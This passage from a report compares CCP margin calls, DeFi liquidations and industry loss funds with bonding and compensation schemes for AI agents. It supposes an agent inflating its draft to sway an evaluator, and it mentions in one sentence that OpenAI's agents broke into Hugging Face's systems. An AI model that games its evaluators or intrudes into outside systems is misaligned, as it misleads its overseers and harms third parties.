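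International guidance has concentrated on making calls easier to predict. BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO's *Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin in centrally cleared markets* (2025) makes ten proposals. CCPs would give members a simulator that shows what they would owe under stress, disclose which tools they use against procyclicality, and publish a standard measure that compares margin increases over one day and over 20 business days with the change in volatility. The proposals don't require any particular tool or set a maximum increase, and each CCP would decide for itself how to balance the coverage, cost and responsiveness of its margin. Consultation respondents who ranked the three always put coverage first (BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO, 2025).

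In May, CPMI-IOSCO (2026) proposed amendments that would add these ideas to the official guidance, and took comments until 30 June. ISDA (2026) wants the simulators to replay a crisis day by day, because the margin due on one day depends on what happened on earlier days. According to reports listed in Regulation Asia's *Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures*, CCPs consider the proposed disclosures misleading and ISDA considers the new language watered down. In a response to the earlier draft, ISDA had also asked for more work on keeping margins from falling too low in quiet periods, since clients in particular prefer stable margin.

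### A defect in a shared model

Suppose that a hub sets each agent's bond by the formula

bond = 3 × estimated chance of failure × value of work in progress.

Two hundred agents run on the same model, and each has $100,000 of work in progress. The hub estimates each agent's chance of failure at 2%, so each has posted a $6,000 bond. When somebody finds a defect in the model, the hub raises its estimate to 6%. Each bond rises to $18,000, and the 200 deployers must post another $2.4 million in total. If 30% of them can't pay, the hub suspends 60 agents, and $6 million of work stops.

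Other agents may be waiting for that work. Suppose each of the 200 relies on one of the others, chosen at random, for something it needs. About 42 of the 140 agents still working have lost their supplier. Some will find another, but the hub raises its estimate of their chance of failure to 20%. The bond for each rises from $18,000 to $60,000, which makes a second call of about $1.8 million in total. Their deployers have just paid the first call, so suppose half can't pay this one. Another 21 agents stop, which leaves more agents without a supplier and leads to further calls. Each round is smaller than the last, and by the end about 92 of the 200 agents have stopped.

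The outcome depends heavily on how many suppliers each agent has. If each agent needed work from three others instead of one, about two-thirds of the 140 would lose at least one supplier, and 46 more agents would stop in the second round alone. The effect also depends on which agent is suspended, which an average can hide. In the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues mapped, most buyers clustered around a few sellers. Suspending one of those sellers could hold up hundreds of agents, while suspending an agent that only buys would hold up nobody further down the chain.

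The hub could make matters worse by miscounting failures. If it recorded the 60 suspended jobs as failed, the model's failure rate would appear to be 30%, and the formula would require $90,000 from every agent still working. The hub would make the same mistake as the lender who sees only the price, by treating a shortage of money as evidence of bad work. It should leave out of the count any job that it stopped and any that failed because a suspended agent didn't deliver.

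The first call may not be worth making even if the 6% estimate is right. Suppose a failed job loses its whole $100,000. The 60 suspended agents would have had 3.6 failures on average, so suspending them prevents $360,000 of losses. The other 140 would have 8.4 failures, and the extra $12,000 on each bond gives the victims about $100,000 more. The call is therefore worth about $460,000 to clients, but it interrupts $6 million of work. If delays and restarts cost more than about 8% of the value of that work, clients would be better off without the call. This would change if the defect could cause losses much larger than the job's value, for example by leaking client data.

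This cascade is only a mechanism. None of the works discussed so far documents one among agents, and all of the figures are invented.

### Where the cascade could stop

In the sugar market, members sell the same contracts whose price determines their margin, so their sales can trigger further calls. If an AI agent's deployer posts a bond in dollars or a stablecoin, paying a call doesn't push down any price that the hub uses to set bonds. The failure can then spread only through unfinished work and money that deployers no longer have for other jobs. But if the hub accepts bonds in a volatile token, a fall in the token's price reduces the value of everyone's bond at once. Deployers who sell other holdings of the token to top up their bonds push the price down further, much as forced sales can in crypto lending.

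The assumption that 30% of deployers can't pay may be too pessimistic. In March 2020, clients met 93% of margin calls on time. If deployers did the same, the hub would suspend 14 agents instead of 60, and $1.4 million of work would stop. However, those clients were financial firms and other regular users of derivatives markets, many with cash set aside for margin calls. A small developer may have neither savings nor a credit line, and may be asleep when the call arrives. The hub could give deployers a day or two to pay, or let an agent finish its current work before suspending it.

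A hub could also fix the bond for the length of each job, which would rule out the first call. Deployers would pay the higher rate only when their agents started new work. If jobs lasted five days and started evenly through the week, about 40 agents a day would need another $12,000 each. The $2.4 million would then fall due over five days, and no agent would have to stop halfway through a job. In the meantime, the hub would have less collateral than its own formula required, as the banks did under ISDA's model.

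Fixed collateral terms don't protect a member from other members' problems. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had negotiated loans with margins fixed for several weeks. Brunnermeier and Pedersen recount that other firms with similar strategies faced higher margins, and that the fund still became unable to finance its positions in 1998. Similarly, an agent with a fixed bond could lose a supplier that had no such protection, or lose its clients once they heard about the defect.

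The hardest step to avoid is the simultaneous rise in every agent's estimate. A hub that judged each agent only on its own record would ignore a known defect until each agent had failed because of it, so it has good reason to let one agent's failure affect its estimate for others on the same model. It can still find out which jobs the defect affects before it raises any bonds. If the defect causes errors only in currency conversion, and 50 of the 200 agents do that work, the call falls from $2.4 million to $600,000.

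The hub could also allow for such defects in advance, much as a CCP includes a past crisis in its model. If it gave the 6% estimate a weight of one quarter from the start, each agent would post $9,000 instead of $6,000, and the call after the discovery would be $9,000 instead of $12,000. At a 10% borrowing rate, the extra $3,000 posted at the start would cost each deployer $300 a year.

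## Decentralized lending with automatic liquidation

A margin call protects a CCP only if the member can pay it. Lending protocols on blockchains take collateral before they make a loan, and if the collateral's value falls too far, a program lets other people buy it without waiting for the borrower to pay. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, expects agents to try out financial dealings first in decentralized finance (DeFi), which includes these protocols, because a program can control an account there without passing a bank's identity checks. Gong adds that this doesn't make DeFi safer.

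### Lending to strangers

Aave and MakerDAO (now called Sky) run on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and follow fixed rules. Aave's lenders deposit tokens in shared pools, and borrowers borrow from those pools. MakerDAO's borrowers receive newly created Dai, a stablecoin. Neither protocol checks who its borrowers are, and a borrower identified only by a blockchain address would be hard to sue.

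Instead, the collateral has to be worth more than the loan. A price feed, or oracle, reports what the collateral is worth, and the protocol uses this price to calculate a health factor for each loan:

health factor = (value of collateral × liquidation threshold) / value of debt

The liquidation threshold is the share of the collateral's value that the protocol counts, such as 80%. If a borrower posts several kinds of collateral, the protocol multiplies the value of each by its own threshold and adds up the results. When the health factor drops below 1, anyone can repay some of the debt and take collateral worth slightly more in exchange. These liquidators mostly use bots to find such loans.

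Borrowing less than one owns is useful to someone who wants dollars without selling ether, or wants to buy more ether with borrowed money, but it doesn't help an agent that is short of money. If B has $40 in its wallet and needs $50 for data and computing, a protocol with an 80% threshold would lend it at most $32.

### A loan from start to liquidation

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations*, give the example of a borrower who deposits 3 ether when the price is $3,500. The collateral is worth $10,500, so with a threshold of 80% it supports a debt of $8,400. The borrower borrows the full amount in a stablecoin, which puts the health factor at exactly 1.

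The price then falls to $3,300. The collateral is now worth $9,900, of which $7,920 counts, and the health factor is 7,920/8,400, or about 0.94. A liquidator repays half the debt, the most this protocol allows at once, and receives a 10% bonus. It gets 1.4 ether worth $4,620 for $4,200, a profit of $420 before fees. The borrower still has 1.6 ether, worth $5,280, and owes $4,200, so the health factor is now just above 1. The borrower has lost $420 that it would have kept by repaying the $4,200 itself.

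Liquidators can often take more collateral than is needed to make the loan safe. If the price had fallen only to $3,450, repaying $1,000 would have restored the health factor to 1, but a liquidator could still have repaid $4,200 and earned the full $420. Qin and colleagues conclude that, for this reason, designs with a fixed bonus favor liquidators over borrowers.

The lenders are safe only if liquidators act before the price falls much further. At $3,000, the collateral is worth $9,000, which is still more than the debt. But liquidators take $1.10 of collateral for every dollar they repay, so they would use it all up after repaying about $8,182. The remaining $218 would be bad debt, with no collateral left to cover it. Bad debt becomes unavoidable below $3,080, which is 12% below the starting price. The protocol needs both a correct price and a willing buyer before the price falls that far.

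### Which clearing functions the protocol performs

| Clearing function | In a lending protocol |
|---|---|
| Initial margin | Present: the collateral exceeds the loan from the start |
| Variation margin | Absent: the borrower may add collateral but doesn't have to |
| Closing a failing position | Present: liquidators repay the debt and take the collateral |
| Loss fund | Present in some protocols |
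| Novation | Absent: there is no earlier contract to replace |
| Multilateral netting | Absent: members' debts to one another don't cancel |
| Claim on the borrower's other assets | Absent |

Aave's pool is a little like a CCP, since lenders and borrowers deal with it rather than each other. But the pool doesn't guarantee the lenders' money. If borrowers leave bad debt, the lenders bear the loss unless a loss fund or somebody else covers it.

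Having no claim on the borrower matters most when prices fall quickly. If ether dropped to $2,700 before anyone liquidated the loan, the borrower could abandon $8,100 of collateral and keep the $8,400 it had borrowed. A CCP in that position could pursue the member for the difference.

### Liquidation in ordinary markets

Qin and colleagues counted 28,138 liquidations on Aave, Maker, Compound and dYdX between April 2019 and April 2021. Liquidators took collateral worth $807 million and made about $64 million, or 8% of its value, assuming they sold it immediately at the price the feed reported. They seem to have competed hard, since in 74% of the liquidations with a fixed bonus they paid above-average transaction fees to get onto the blockchain quickly.

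Many liquidators didn't need money of their own because they used flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, including the loan. Qin and colleagues found 623 flash loans used for liquidations, worth $484 million in total.

Bad debt was small by comparison. By the end of April 2021, it had reduced the money available in the newer version of Aave by about $87,000. But the protocols were sensitive to small price changes. Perez, Werner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquidations*, calculated that a 3% move in one asset's price could expose more than $10 million on Compound to liquidation.

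Small loans may go unliquidated, because a liquidator won't act if the transaction fee exceeds the bonus. Assuming a fee of $100, Qin and colleagues identified 350 loans on Compound that were open to liquidation but not worth liquidating. Agents' loans might be much smaller. If a liquidator can repay at most half the debt and receives a 10% bonus, it could earn no more than 50 cents on a $10 loan, so the arrangement would work only on a blockchain with very low fees.

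### March 2020: auctions with almost no bidders

Maker sold collateral by auction instead of offering a fixed bonus. Bidders first competed to repay more of the debt in return for all the collateral in the lot. Once someone offered to repay the full debt, they competed to accept less collateral, and the borrower got the rest back. With enough bidders, an auction can leave the borrower with more than a fixed bonus would.

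Ether lost more than half its value over 36 hours on 12 and 13 March 2020. According to MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020), this triggered 4,447 auctions of collateral from about 1,200 loans. Only about four operators, known as keepers, were bidding. The Maker Foundation ran one, and its bot had technical problems for several hours. Another ran out of Dai, which had become scarce and which bidders needed to pay with. The other two submitted many bids of almost nothing.

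Keepers won auction lots of up to 50 ether, worth about $4,400 at the day's low, for a fraction of one Dai. Normally somebody would have outbid them, but Ethereum was so congested that fees rose sharply and many transactions arrived late or failed. The research company Whiterabbit counted 1,462 such auctions, with losses of $8.3 million, according to the crypto news site ForkLog.

Borrowers bore some of that loss, since they would otherwise have received whatever remained after their debts were repaid. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) reports that they got up to $2.5 million less than they might have if the auctions had worked. The rest of the loss left Maker with too little money to cover the Dai it had issued. MakerDAO estimated the shortfall at just over 5.4 million Dai, though other estimates ranged from $4 million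 to $6 million.

Maker covered the shortfall by creating 20,980 new MKR, the tokens that carry votes on how the protocol works, and selling them for 5.3 million Dai. This diluted the existing MKR holders, so the people who had chosen the auction rules bore the loss when those rules failed. Borrowers who had lost all their collateral got no compensation.

Congestion also delayed the price feed. MakerDAO argues that this helped borrowers by giving them more time to add collateral. The delay also meant that a loan could go to auction after its collateral had lost more value, which was worse for the protocol.

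Maker then increased the maximum lot from 50 to 500 ether and lengthened auctions, according to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*. Larger lots mean fewer auctions, but each bidder needs more money. *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system* (Kjaeer, 2021) found that Maker's liquidations worked well most of the time but struggled under stress, and left open how a redesigned auction would perform.

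### October 2025: closing the winners' positions

Some derivatives exchanges also liquidate automatically. Many of them offer perpetual futures, which have no expiry date and let traders bet on a price while posting only a fraction of the position's value. When an exchange liquidates a position too late, it lacks money it owes to a trader on the other side.

*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) describes a trader who posts $1,000 as collateral for a $10,000 bet that a price will rise. The exchange plans to close the position after a 9% fall, when $100 of collateral is left. But if the price drops 12% first, the trader has lost $1,200, and the exchange is short by $200. If its insurance fund can't cover such losses, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging, which means it closes some of the winning traders' positions early and keeps part of their profits. In this case, a trader who had gained $1,200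 on the other side might receive only $1,000.

On 10 October 2025, several exchanges did this during a crash in crypto prices. Hyperliquid closed positions worth about $2.1 billion in 12 minutes, according to Chitra. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) gives a total of $2.05 billion, concentrated in a five-minute window. These figures measure the size of the positions, not losses. Chitra estimates that Hyperliquid took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more from winning traders than it needed to cover the shortfall. The estimate depends on which alternative rule he compares Hyperliquid's with.

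Neither Binance nor Hyperliquid is fully decentralized, so this was not a test of fully decentralized finance. Binance, which also used auto-deleveraging that day, is a centralized company that holds its customers' collateral. Hyperliquid is a hybrid. Anyone can deposit and withdraw, but a smaller group controls its price feeds, its markets and the rules that keep it solvent. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) points out that outsiders can reconstruct Hyperliquid's decisions in detail but can't fully audit Binance's. Hyperliquid's mistakes are therefore better documented, but not necessarily worse. Chitra's own comparison suggests that Binance overused auto-deleveraging far more than Hyperliquid did.

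Auto-deleveraging can also harm traders who did nothing wrong. Both Binance and Hyperliquid choose whose positions to close by multiplying each trader's profit by their leverage, which is the size of the position relative to the collateral. Some traders with large profits have lost positions despite having little leverage. If a trader was using the position to protect against losses elsewhere, that protection disappears during the crash. Chitra proves that, in his model, no rule can guarantee the exchange's solvency, its revenue and fairness to traders all at once.

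The method at least has winners to draw on, which a hub wouldn't have after a common failure among agents.

### When the price feed is wrong

Liquidators act on the price the feed reports, even if it is wrong. Qin and colleagues found that an irregular price for Dai on Compound in November 2020 set off a wave of liquidations that earned liquidators $8.4 million.

Smaller errors can do similar damage because many borrowers keep their collateral only slightly above the level that triggers liquidation. Bloomberg's *DeFi Rescue Hurts Anti-Wall Street Pitch After $10 Billion Run* describes "looping", in which a borrower repeatedly deposits what it has borrowed and borrows against it to increase its returns. Such loans can have a health factor as low as 1.02 or 1.03.

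On 10 March 2026, an automated program called the CAPO Risk Agent updated a setting in Aave's price feed. The update made wstETH, a token representing ether that earns interest for helping to run Ethereum, appear about 2.85% cheaper than it was, enough to lower a health factor from 1.02 to 0.99. LlamaRisk, one of Aave's risk advisers, reports roughly $26.6 million of liquidations in its *Post-Mortem* (2026). They affected 34 accounts, whose owners will receive compensation, according to The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026). LlamaRisk sees considerable room to improve the testing and oversight of automated risk systems.

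Five weeks later, the feed reported a price that was too high. The Kelp DAO project issues rsETH, another token representing interest-earning ether. Copies of rsETH exist on other blockchains, and a bridge on Ethereum holds the rsETH that backs them. On 18 April 2026, an attacker used a forged message to make the bridge release 116,500 rsETH that should have stayed locked. The attacker deposited 89,567 of these tokens, worth $221 million at the reported price, on Aave and borrowed other tokens worth $193 million.

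Liquidators couldn't liquidate these loans because the feed still used the exchange rate from before the theft, which kept their health factors at around 1.01 to 1.03. Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) says that Aave's contracts, price feeds and liquidations all worked as designed. That may be true, but the design included no automatic way to detect that some of the tokens had lost their backing.

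On the largest loan, the attacker owed $121 million against collateral with a reported value of $131 million. Aave estimated that if Kelp spread the loss across all rsETH, each token would lose about 15% of its value. The collateral for this loan would then be worth $111 million, and bad debt across Aave would total $123.7 million. If Kelp instead confined the loss to the copies on other blockchains, bad debt would total $230.1 million.

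Depositors withdrew about $9 billion within days, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Hack Sparks $9 Billion Outflows From Biggest DeFi Lender*. By then, borrowers had taken almost all the ether in several of Aave's pools, so a liquidator that seized ether collateral would have received a claim on the pool instead of ether it could sell. The blockchain itself was working, unlike in March 2020, but liquidation slowed because liquidators couldn't get their money out.

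Aave's loss fund, Umbrella, had about $54 million for the ether pool in its main Ethereum market. By the time of the incident report, the owners of about 80% of that money had started the withdrawal process. The report recommended pausing the fund to keep them from taking the money out. The fund didn't cover Aave's markets on other blockchains.

People eventually had to intervene. A security council on Arbitrum, one of the affected blockchains, froze about 30,766 of the attacker's ether, which Glassnode's *Anatomy of a Liquidity Freeze* values at $71 million. Aave's token holders voted to temporarily set a false price for rsETH in the feed so that liquidators could close the attacker's loans. The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions* (2026) puts contributions to the rescue at more than $320 million. By late May Aave had declared its markets back to normal,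 but in August its deposits were still 43% lower than before the theft, according to Protos' *Aave TVL still down 43% since KelpDAO hack*.

According to ForkLog, Aave has since added the reliability of bridges to its criteria for accepting collateral. Automatic lending removes the need to investigate borrowers, but someone still has to assess their collateral in advance, much as a CCP vets its members.

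### What agents could liquidate

Automatic liquidation works when the collateral and the debt both have a live price and somebody can buy the collateral immediately. A loan of stablecoins to an agent meets these conditions if the agent posts ether or another heavily traded token as collateral. The protocol works the same way when the borrower is a program.

A prepaid balance can meet these conditions more easily. When A buys data from C through an x402 payment channel, a smart contract holds A's deposit and returns whatever A doesn't spend, so no liquidator has to sell anything. If the deposit were just a credit in C's accounts, its value would depend on whether C stayed in business, and nobody quotes a live price for that risk.

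An accepted invoice has a fixed amount, but anyone buying it would first want to check whether the manufacturer will pay. That might take minutes for a well-known company and days for an obscure one. Standard computing hours could serve as collateral if people traded them often enough to produce a reliable price.

B's half-written study meets neither condition, and it has no current price. Suppose A has paid B $60 in advance and holds the draft as collateral. A liquidator would have to read the draft before bidding. Only one agent might be able to finish it, and that agent could bid almost nothing, as Maker's keepers did when they had no competition.

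B could instead post ether as security for the study. The collateral would then have a live price, but the debt still wouldn't, because B owes a piece of research. The hub could fix the debt at $800, the size of the bond in the earlier examples, and sell the ether if it no longer covered that sum. This would protect the value of the bond, but the hub still wouldn't know whether B was going to deliver.

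### An evaluator in place of the price feed

To find that out, the hub would need an evaluator to estimate what the unfinished study was worth. The borrower can influence an evaluator's estimate more easily than a market price. Someone with 3 ether can't noticeably move the price of ether, but B writes the draft that the evaluator reads and can make it look better than it is. If a price feed is wrong, traders can compare it with prices on other exchanges, but B's draft has no market price to check the estimate against.

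Repeated estimates can also trigger liquidations by chance. Suppose the draft's true value gives B a health factor of 1.10, and the evaluator's estimates have a standard deviation of 10%. A single estimate then has about an 18% chance of putting the health factor below 1. If the hub gets an independent estimate each day from Monday to Friday, the chance that at least one puts it below 1 is about 63%.

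Averaging all five estimates before acting would cut the chance of a mistake to about 2%, but the hub would have to wait until Friday to act on a real problem. Averaging also helps less if the same model produces every estimate. An error in that model could affect every draft it values, just as one wrong setting affected 34 accounts on Aave.

Something similar to the rsETH theft could happen here. If C's data are found to be false on Thursday, Wednesday's estimate will still show a healthy draft. The hub would need to connect news about C with every study that uses C's data, but the evaluator may not know where the data came from.

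Evaluators can also be overwhelmed. Just as four keepers couldn't handle 4,447 auctions, a small group of expert reviewers couldn't handle hundreds of studies at once if someone discovered a defect in a widely used model that put them all in doubt. A hub that relied on such reviewers would need extra ones on call, or a rule for what happens when no verdict arrives in time.

A hub has an advantage over a lending protocol because it can usually wait before acting. Ether can lose 12% of its value within hours, so a protocol that pauses for a second opinion may end up with bad debt. A half-written study keeps about the same value over that time. Unless the deadline is very close, the hub can ask a second evaluator and hear from B's deployer before it takes the work away from B.

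## Default waterfalls and shared loss funds

When Maker's auctions failed in March 2020, the holders of its MKR tokens paid for the shortfall. A CCP also needs someone to cover the losses that exceed a failed member's collateral, and its default waterfall sets in advance the order in which parties pay.

### Who pays, and in what order

UK law, in *Requirements for CCPs*, sets the order of the first four layers. The Bank of England's *2025 CCP Stress Test* adds the fifth, and CCPs' own rules generally provide for the sixth.

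1. The failed member's margin. The member that took the risk pays first, so it has a reason to limit that risk.
2. The failed member's contribution to the default fund, a pool to which all members contribute. This serves the same purpose when the loss is larger than the margin.
3. Some of the CCP's own capital, often called skin in the game. The CCP's owners lose money if it admits weak members or sets margin too low.
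4. The other members' contributions to the default fund. These spread a loss that would be too large for one party.
5. Further calls on the surviving members. The CCP doesn't hold this money in advance, so it depends on members being able to pay during a crisis.
6. Loss allocation. The CCP pays members less than it owes them, or cancels contracts, to avoid failing itself.

The CCP can't use the surviving members' margin to cover another member's default. That margin secures their own trades, and without it the CCP would have no protection if one of them failed next.

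### Cover-1 and Cover-2

CPSS-IOSCO's *Principles for financial market infrastructures* (2012), the international standards for CCPs, set the minimum size of these resources. Under Cover-1, a CCP must be able to absorb the failure of the member that would cause it the largest loss in "extreme but plausible" market conditions. Under Cover-2, it must be able to absorb the failure of the two members that would cause the largest loss. New Zealand's version of the rules, reproduced on regalert.today, applies Cover-2 to CCPs that clear complex products or are important to several countries' financial systems, and Cover-1 to the rest. Both standards count a member and its affiliates as one member.

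The Bank of England tested the three UK CCPs against a scenario it expected about once in 3,500 events, in which the FTSE 100 fell by 16% in two days. It assumed that the two members whose failure would use the most shared resources defaulted together. ICE Clear Europe's futures and options service was the worst affected, using 19% of its surviving members' contributions. Two of LCH's four services needed nothing beyond what the failed members had posted.

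The Bank of England also ran about 1,000 severe scenarios, chosen from 50,000, through its own model. Fewer than ten exhausted the resources that any CCP held in advance. The results are reassuring for two failures in financial markets, but the same funds might not survive four.

### Four failures from one cause

Suppose a CCP has ten members. Each has posted 60 of margin and paid 10 into the default fund, and the CCP has set aside 5 of its own capital. A failure costs 100. If one member fails, its margin covers 60, its fund contribution 10 and the CCP's capital 5. The other nine members pay the remaining 25 out of the 90 they have in the fund.

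| Failures | Total loss | Paid by failed members | Paid by the CCP | Paid from survivors' contributions | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 | 5 | 25 of 90 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 140 | 5 | 55 of 80 | 0 |
| 3 | 300 | 210 | 5 | 70 of 70 | 15 |
| 4 | 400 | 280 | 5 | 60 of 60 | 55 |

The CCP meets Cover-2 comfortably, yet a third failure empties the fund. Each additional failure adds 30 to the bill for the survivors and removes one member's 10 from the money available to pay it. For k failures, the resources are sufficient only if

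k × (loss − margin) ≤ whole default fund + CCP's capital.

Here the right-hand side is 105 and each failure uses 40, so the limit is two failures. Four failures use 160, which is 55 more than is available.

How often this happens depends on whether the members fail for the same reason. Suppose each of the ten members has a 5% chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, three or more members fail in about 1.2% of years. If all ten members run their agents on one model and fail together, the fund runs out in 5% of years, and the uncovered loss is 295. The average number of failures is the same in both cases.

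Adding members protects against independent failures but not against failures with a shared cause. With 100 members on the same terms, the resources would cover 25 failures, and independent failures would almost never exceed that number. But if 30 members failed together because they shared a model with a serious defect, the loss would exceed the resources by 195.

A hub could therefore apply Cover-1 to models instead of members, much as the standard groups a member with its affiliates. If six of the ten members used the same model, the fund would have to cover six failures, and each member's contribution would rise from 10 to 23.5. Even a fund of that size might be too small, since different models share many errors.

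The later layers are also weaker when several members fail from the same cause. To cover the missing 55, the CCP would have to collect about 9 more from each of the six survivors, which have already lost 10 each. Some survivors may use the same model as the failed members and be about to fail too. If nobody could pay, a hub for agents would have to cut its payments to clients, because it has no winning traders whose gains it could reduce. Clients would receive about 86 cents for each dollar they had lost.

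### The Nasdaq Clearing default

Nasdaq Clearing's default fund in Sweden took a large loss in September 2018, when a single trader defaulted. Einar Aas, a Norwegian, had bet that the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices would narrow. On 10 September it widened by €5.56. The largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60, according to *Deconstructing a Default* (2018), an article from the derivatives trade body FIA. Aas couldn't meet a margin call, and Nasdaq Clearing declared him in default the next morning.

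After an auction, the loss beyond Aas's collateral was €114 million. Nasdaq Clearing paid €7 million of it and the other members' default fund paid €107 million, about two-thirds of what the fund held. Buli (2021) reported for Reuters that members had two business days to make up the loss or be in default themselves. They had refilled the fund by 17 September.

Nasdaq Clearing had raised its commodities fund to €166 million just ten days before the default. On 1 March the fund held €74 million, according to Reuters' *High stakes* (2018). Reuters concluded that the loss would have exceeded the buffers if the fund had not been increased. That may be too strong, because Nasdaq Clearing had another layer of capital and a general fund behind the commodities fund.

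The margin had been too low for the position. BIS Quarterly Review's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018) explains that Nasdaq Clearing based it on the largest two-day price moves of the previous year, plus 25%, but gave Aas a 50% discount because Nordic and German prices usually moved together. It charged nothing extra for the size of his position, although he held a large part of a shrinking market. A longer price history alone probably would not have solved the problem, because no daily change in the previous seven years had been even a third as large. An extra charge for size looks like the better remedy. The head of a rival clearing house told FIA's conference that her firm's charge would have covered the loss, though she was speaking with hindsight.

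Lehman Brothers' interest rate swaps at a London CCP had a face value of $9 trillion, but closing them used only about a third of Lehman's margin. The swaps were more balanced than Aas's position, and many more firms traded them.

In *Warning and administrative fine* (2021), the Swedish regulator Finansinspektionen found serious faults in how Nasdaq Clearing chose and monitored its members. The minimum capital required of a member depended on its category, not on how much it had at risk. Nasdaq Clearing checked members' finances only once a year, using their latest annual reports. Aas was the only private individual among its clearing members, and the regulator considered admitting an individual much riskier than admitting a company.

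Nasdaq Clearing also kept Aas's positions for much longer than it should have. The auction had sold contracts that roughly offset the positions, not the positions themselves, and Nasdaq Clearing held both sets until June 2019, although its own plans allowed two to four days for most of these contracts. It argued that the two sets cancelled each other perfectly, but the regulator found differences in their terms and payment timing.

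The decision also covered insufficient margin calls caused by a configuration error. Finansinspektionen (2021) later clarified that it had not established a link between this error and the losses from the default. Courts reduced the fine from SEK 300 million to SEK 250 million, and the case ended in October 2023, according to Finansinspektionen's *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*.

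Nasdaq Clearing paid its members about €20 million in partial compensation. It put their final losses at SEK 250 million to SEK 350 million, or very roughly €25 million to €35 million. That is much less than the €107 million the fund paid out in September, but members had to provide the full amount at once.

### Refunding clients and compensating outsiders

A hub for agents could set up a shared fund to repay clients who paid for bad work. Escrow already returns the money when an evaluator rejects a job, so the fund would mainly cover defects found after payment and small purchases that nobody evaluates.

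This fund could owe at most the total of the fees it covers. If the hub guarantees 10,000 jobs at $100 each, it would lose $1 million if every agent failed. With a 5% failure rate, it would expect to pay $50,000, or $5 a job. The fund could hold enough to cover a much worse year, and its terms could exclude other losses, such as the manufacturer's failed product launch.

Harm to outsiders has no such ceiling. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, so no agreed price limited its loss. A fund could limit what it paid, but the limit wouldn't reduce the damage or stop the victim from suing for the rest. If the fund held $1 million and faced $5 million of valid claims, it could pay 20 cents on the dollar.

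A voluntary fund would also do nothing for an outsider harmed by an agent whose deployer had never joined. Clients can protect themselves by choosing an agent that belongs to the hub's scheme, but outsiders have no say in which agent harms them. Funds for outsiders therefore tend to rely on laws that require an industry to pay.

### Reactors, oil tankers and untraced drivers

The US nuclear industry also has a waterfall, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of a reactor site buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country pays a retrospective premium, which falls due only after the accident. Since an adjustment in 2023, this premium has been capped at about $158 million per reactor for each accident, plus a possible surcharge for legal costs, with no more than about $25 million of the premium payable in a year. With some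 95 reactors in the country, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. If damages exceed that amount, Congress decides what to do.

Retrospective premiums tie up little money in advance, but they work only if members still exist and can pay when the premiums are called. A reactor operator is easy to trace because it has a licence, a regulator and a large plant. An agent's deployer could close its company before a premium was called, and a small deployer might have no bank or parent company to guarantee its payment.

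For oil spills from tankers, international conventions divide the cost between shipowners and oil companies. The shipowner pays first, usually through compulsory insurance, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. The 1992 Fund then raises the total available to 203 million special drawing rights (an International Monetary Fund unit), or somewhat under $300 million. Its money comes from companies and other bodies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. Some countries also belong to a supplementary fund that raises the total to 750 million special drawing rights, about $1 billion.

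These limits can leave much of victims' losses uncompensated. After the tanker Prestige sank off Spain in 2002, expected claims were so much larger than the roughly €172 million available that the 1992 Fund at first paid only 15% of each approved claim.

People harmed by AI agents may not know who harmed them, as already happens with some road accidents. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers and charges the cost to motor insurers, which pass it on to their customers. It limits payments for property damage but not for personal injury.

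| Scheme | Who pays | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear industry | The operator's insurer, then all reactor operators | About $16 billion per accident |
| International oil spill funds | The shipowner, then large receivers of oil | 203 million or 750 million special drawing rights per spill |
| Motor Insurers' Bureau | All motor insurers | For property damage only |

The oil funds may be the most useful model for agents. They charge an industry that benefits from the dangerous activity, based on the volume of that activity and regardless of fault. A similar fund could charge model developers or large buyers of agents' work, which are easier to find than thousands of deployers. But an oil spill has a visible source and causes damage that is fairly well understood. A fund for agents would first have to prove that an agent caused the harm, and then estimate the cost of losses such as leaked data.

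### Insurance for AI failures

Private insurers began to sell more cover for AI in 2025 while trying to limit what their older policies might pay. Munich Re had insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that opened in July 2025, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits.

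Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for US insurers, prepared optional clauses that insurers could use from January 2026 to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them.

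Insurers can sell new cover for AI while excluding it from general liability policies. An insurer can test one chatbot, estimate how often it fails and set a limit on the policy. It has much less control over its exposure under a general liability policy that never mentions AI, especially if thousands of customers use the same model and claim on the same day. But general liability insurance often pays when a business injures outsiders or damages their property, so if the exclusions spread, a deployer might be insured for its own losses but not for the harm it causes to others.

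No pooled fund dedicated to harm from AI agents appears to be operating. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that governments require AI developers to pay for a state indemnity against catastrophes too large for private insurers. Each developer's fee would depend on experts' estimates of its risk. Trout recommends spending the fees on safety research, so the state would still have to find most of the money after a catastrophe. The scheme is closer to a government guarantee than to a default fund, and it is aimed at developers of powerful models rather than deployers whose agents sell market studies.

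### Paying for agents one did not choose

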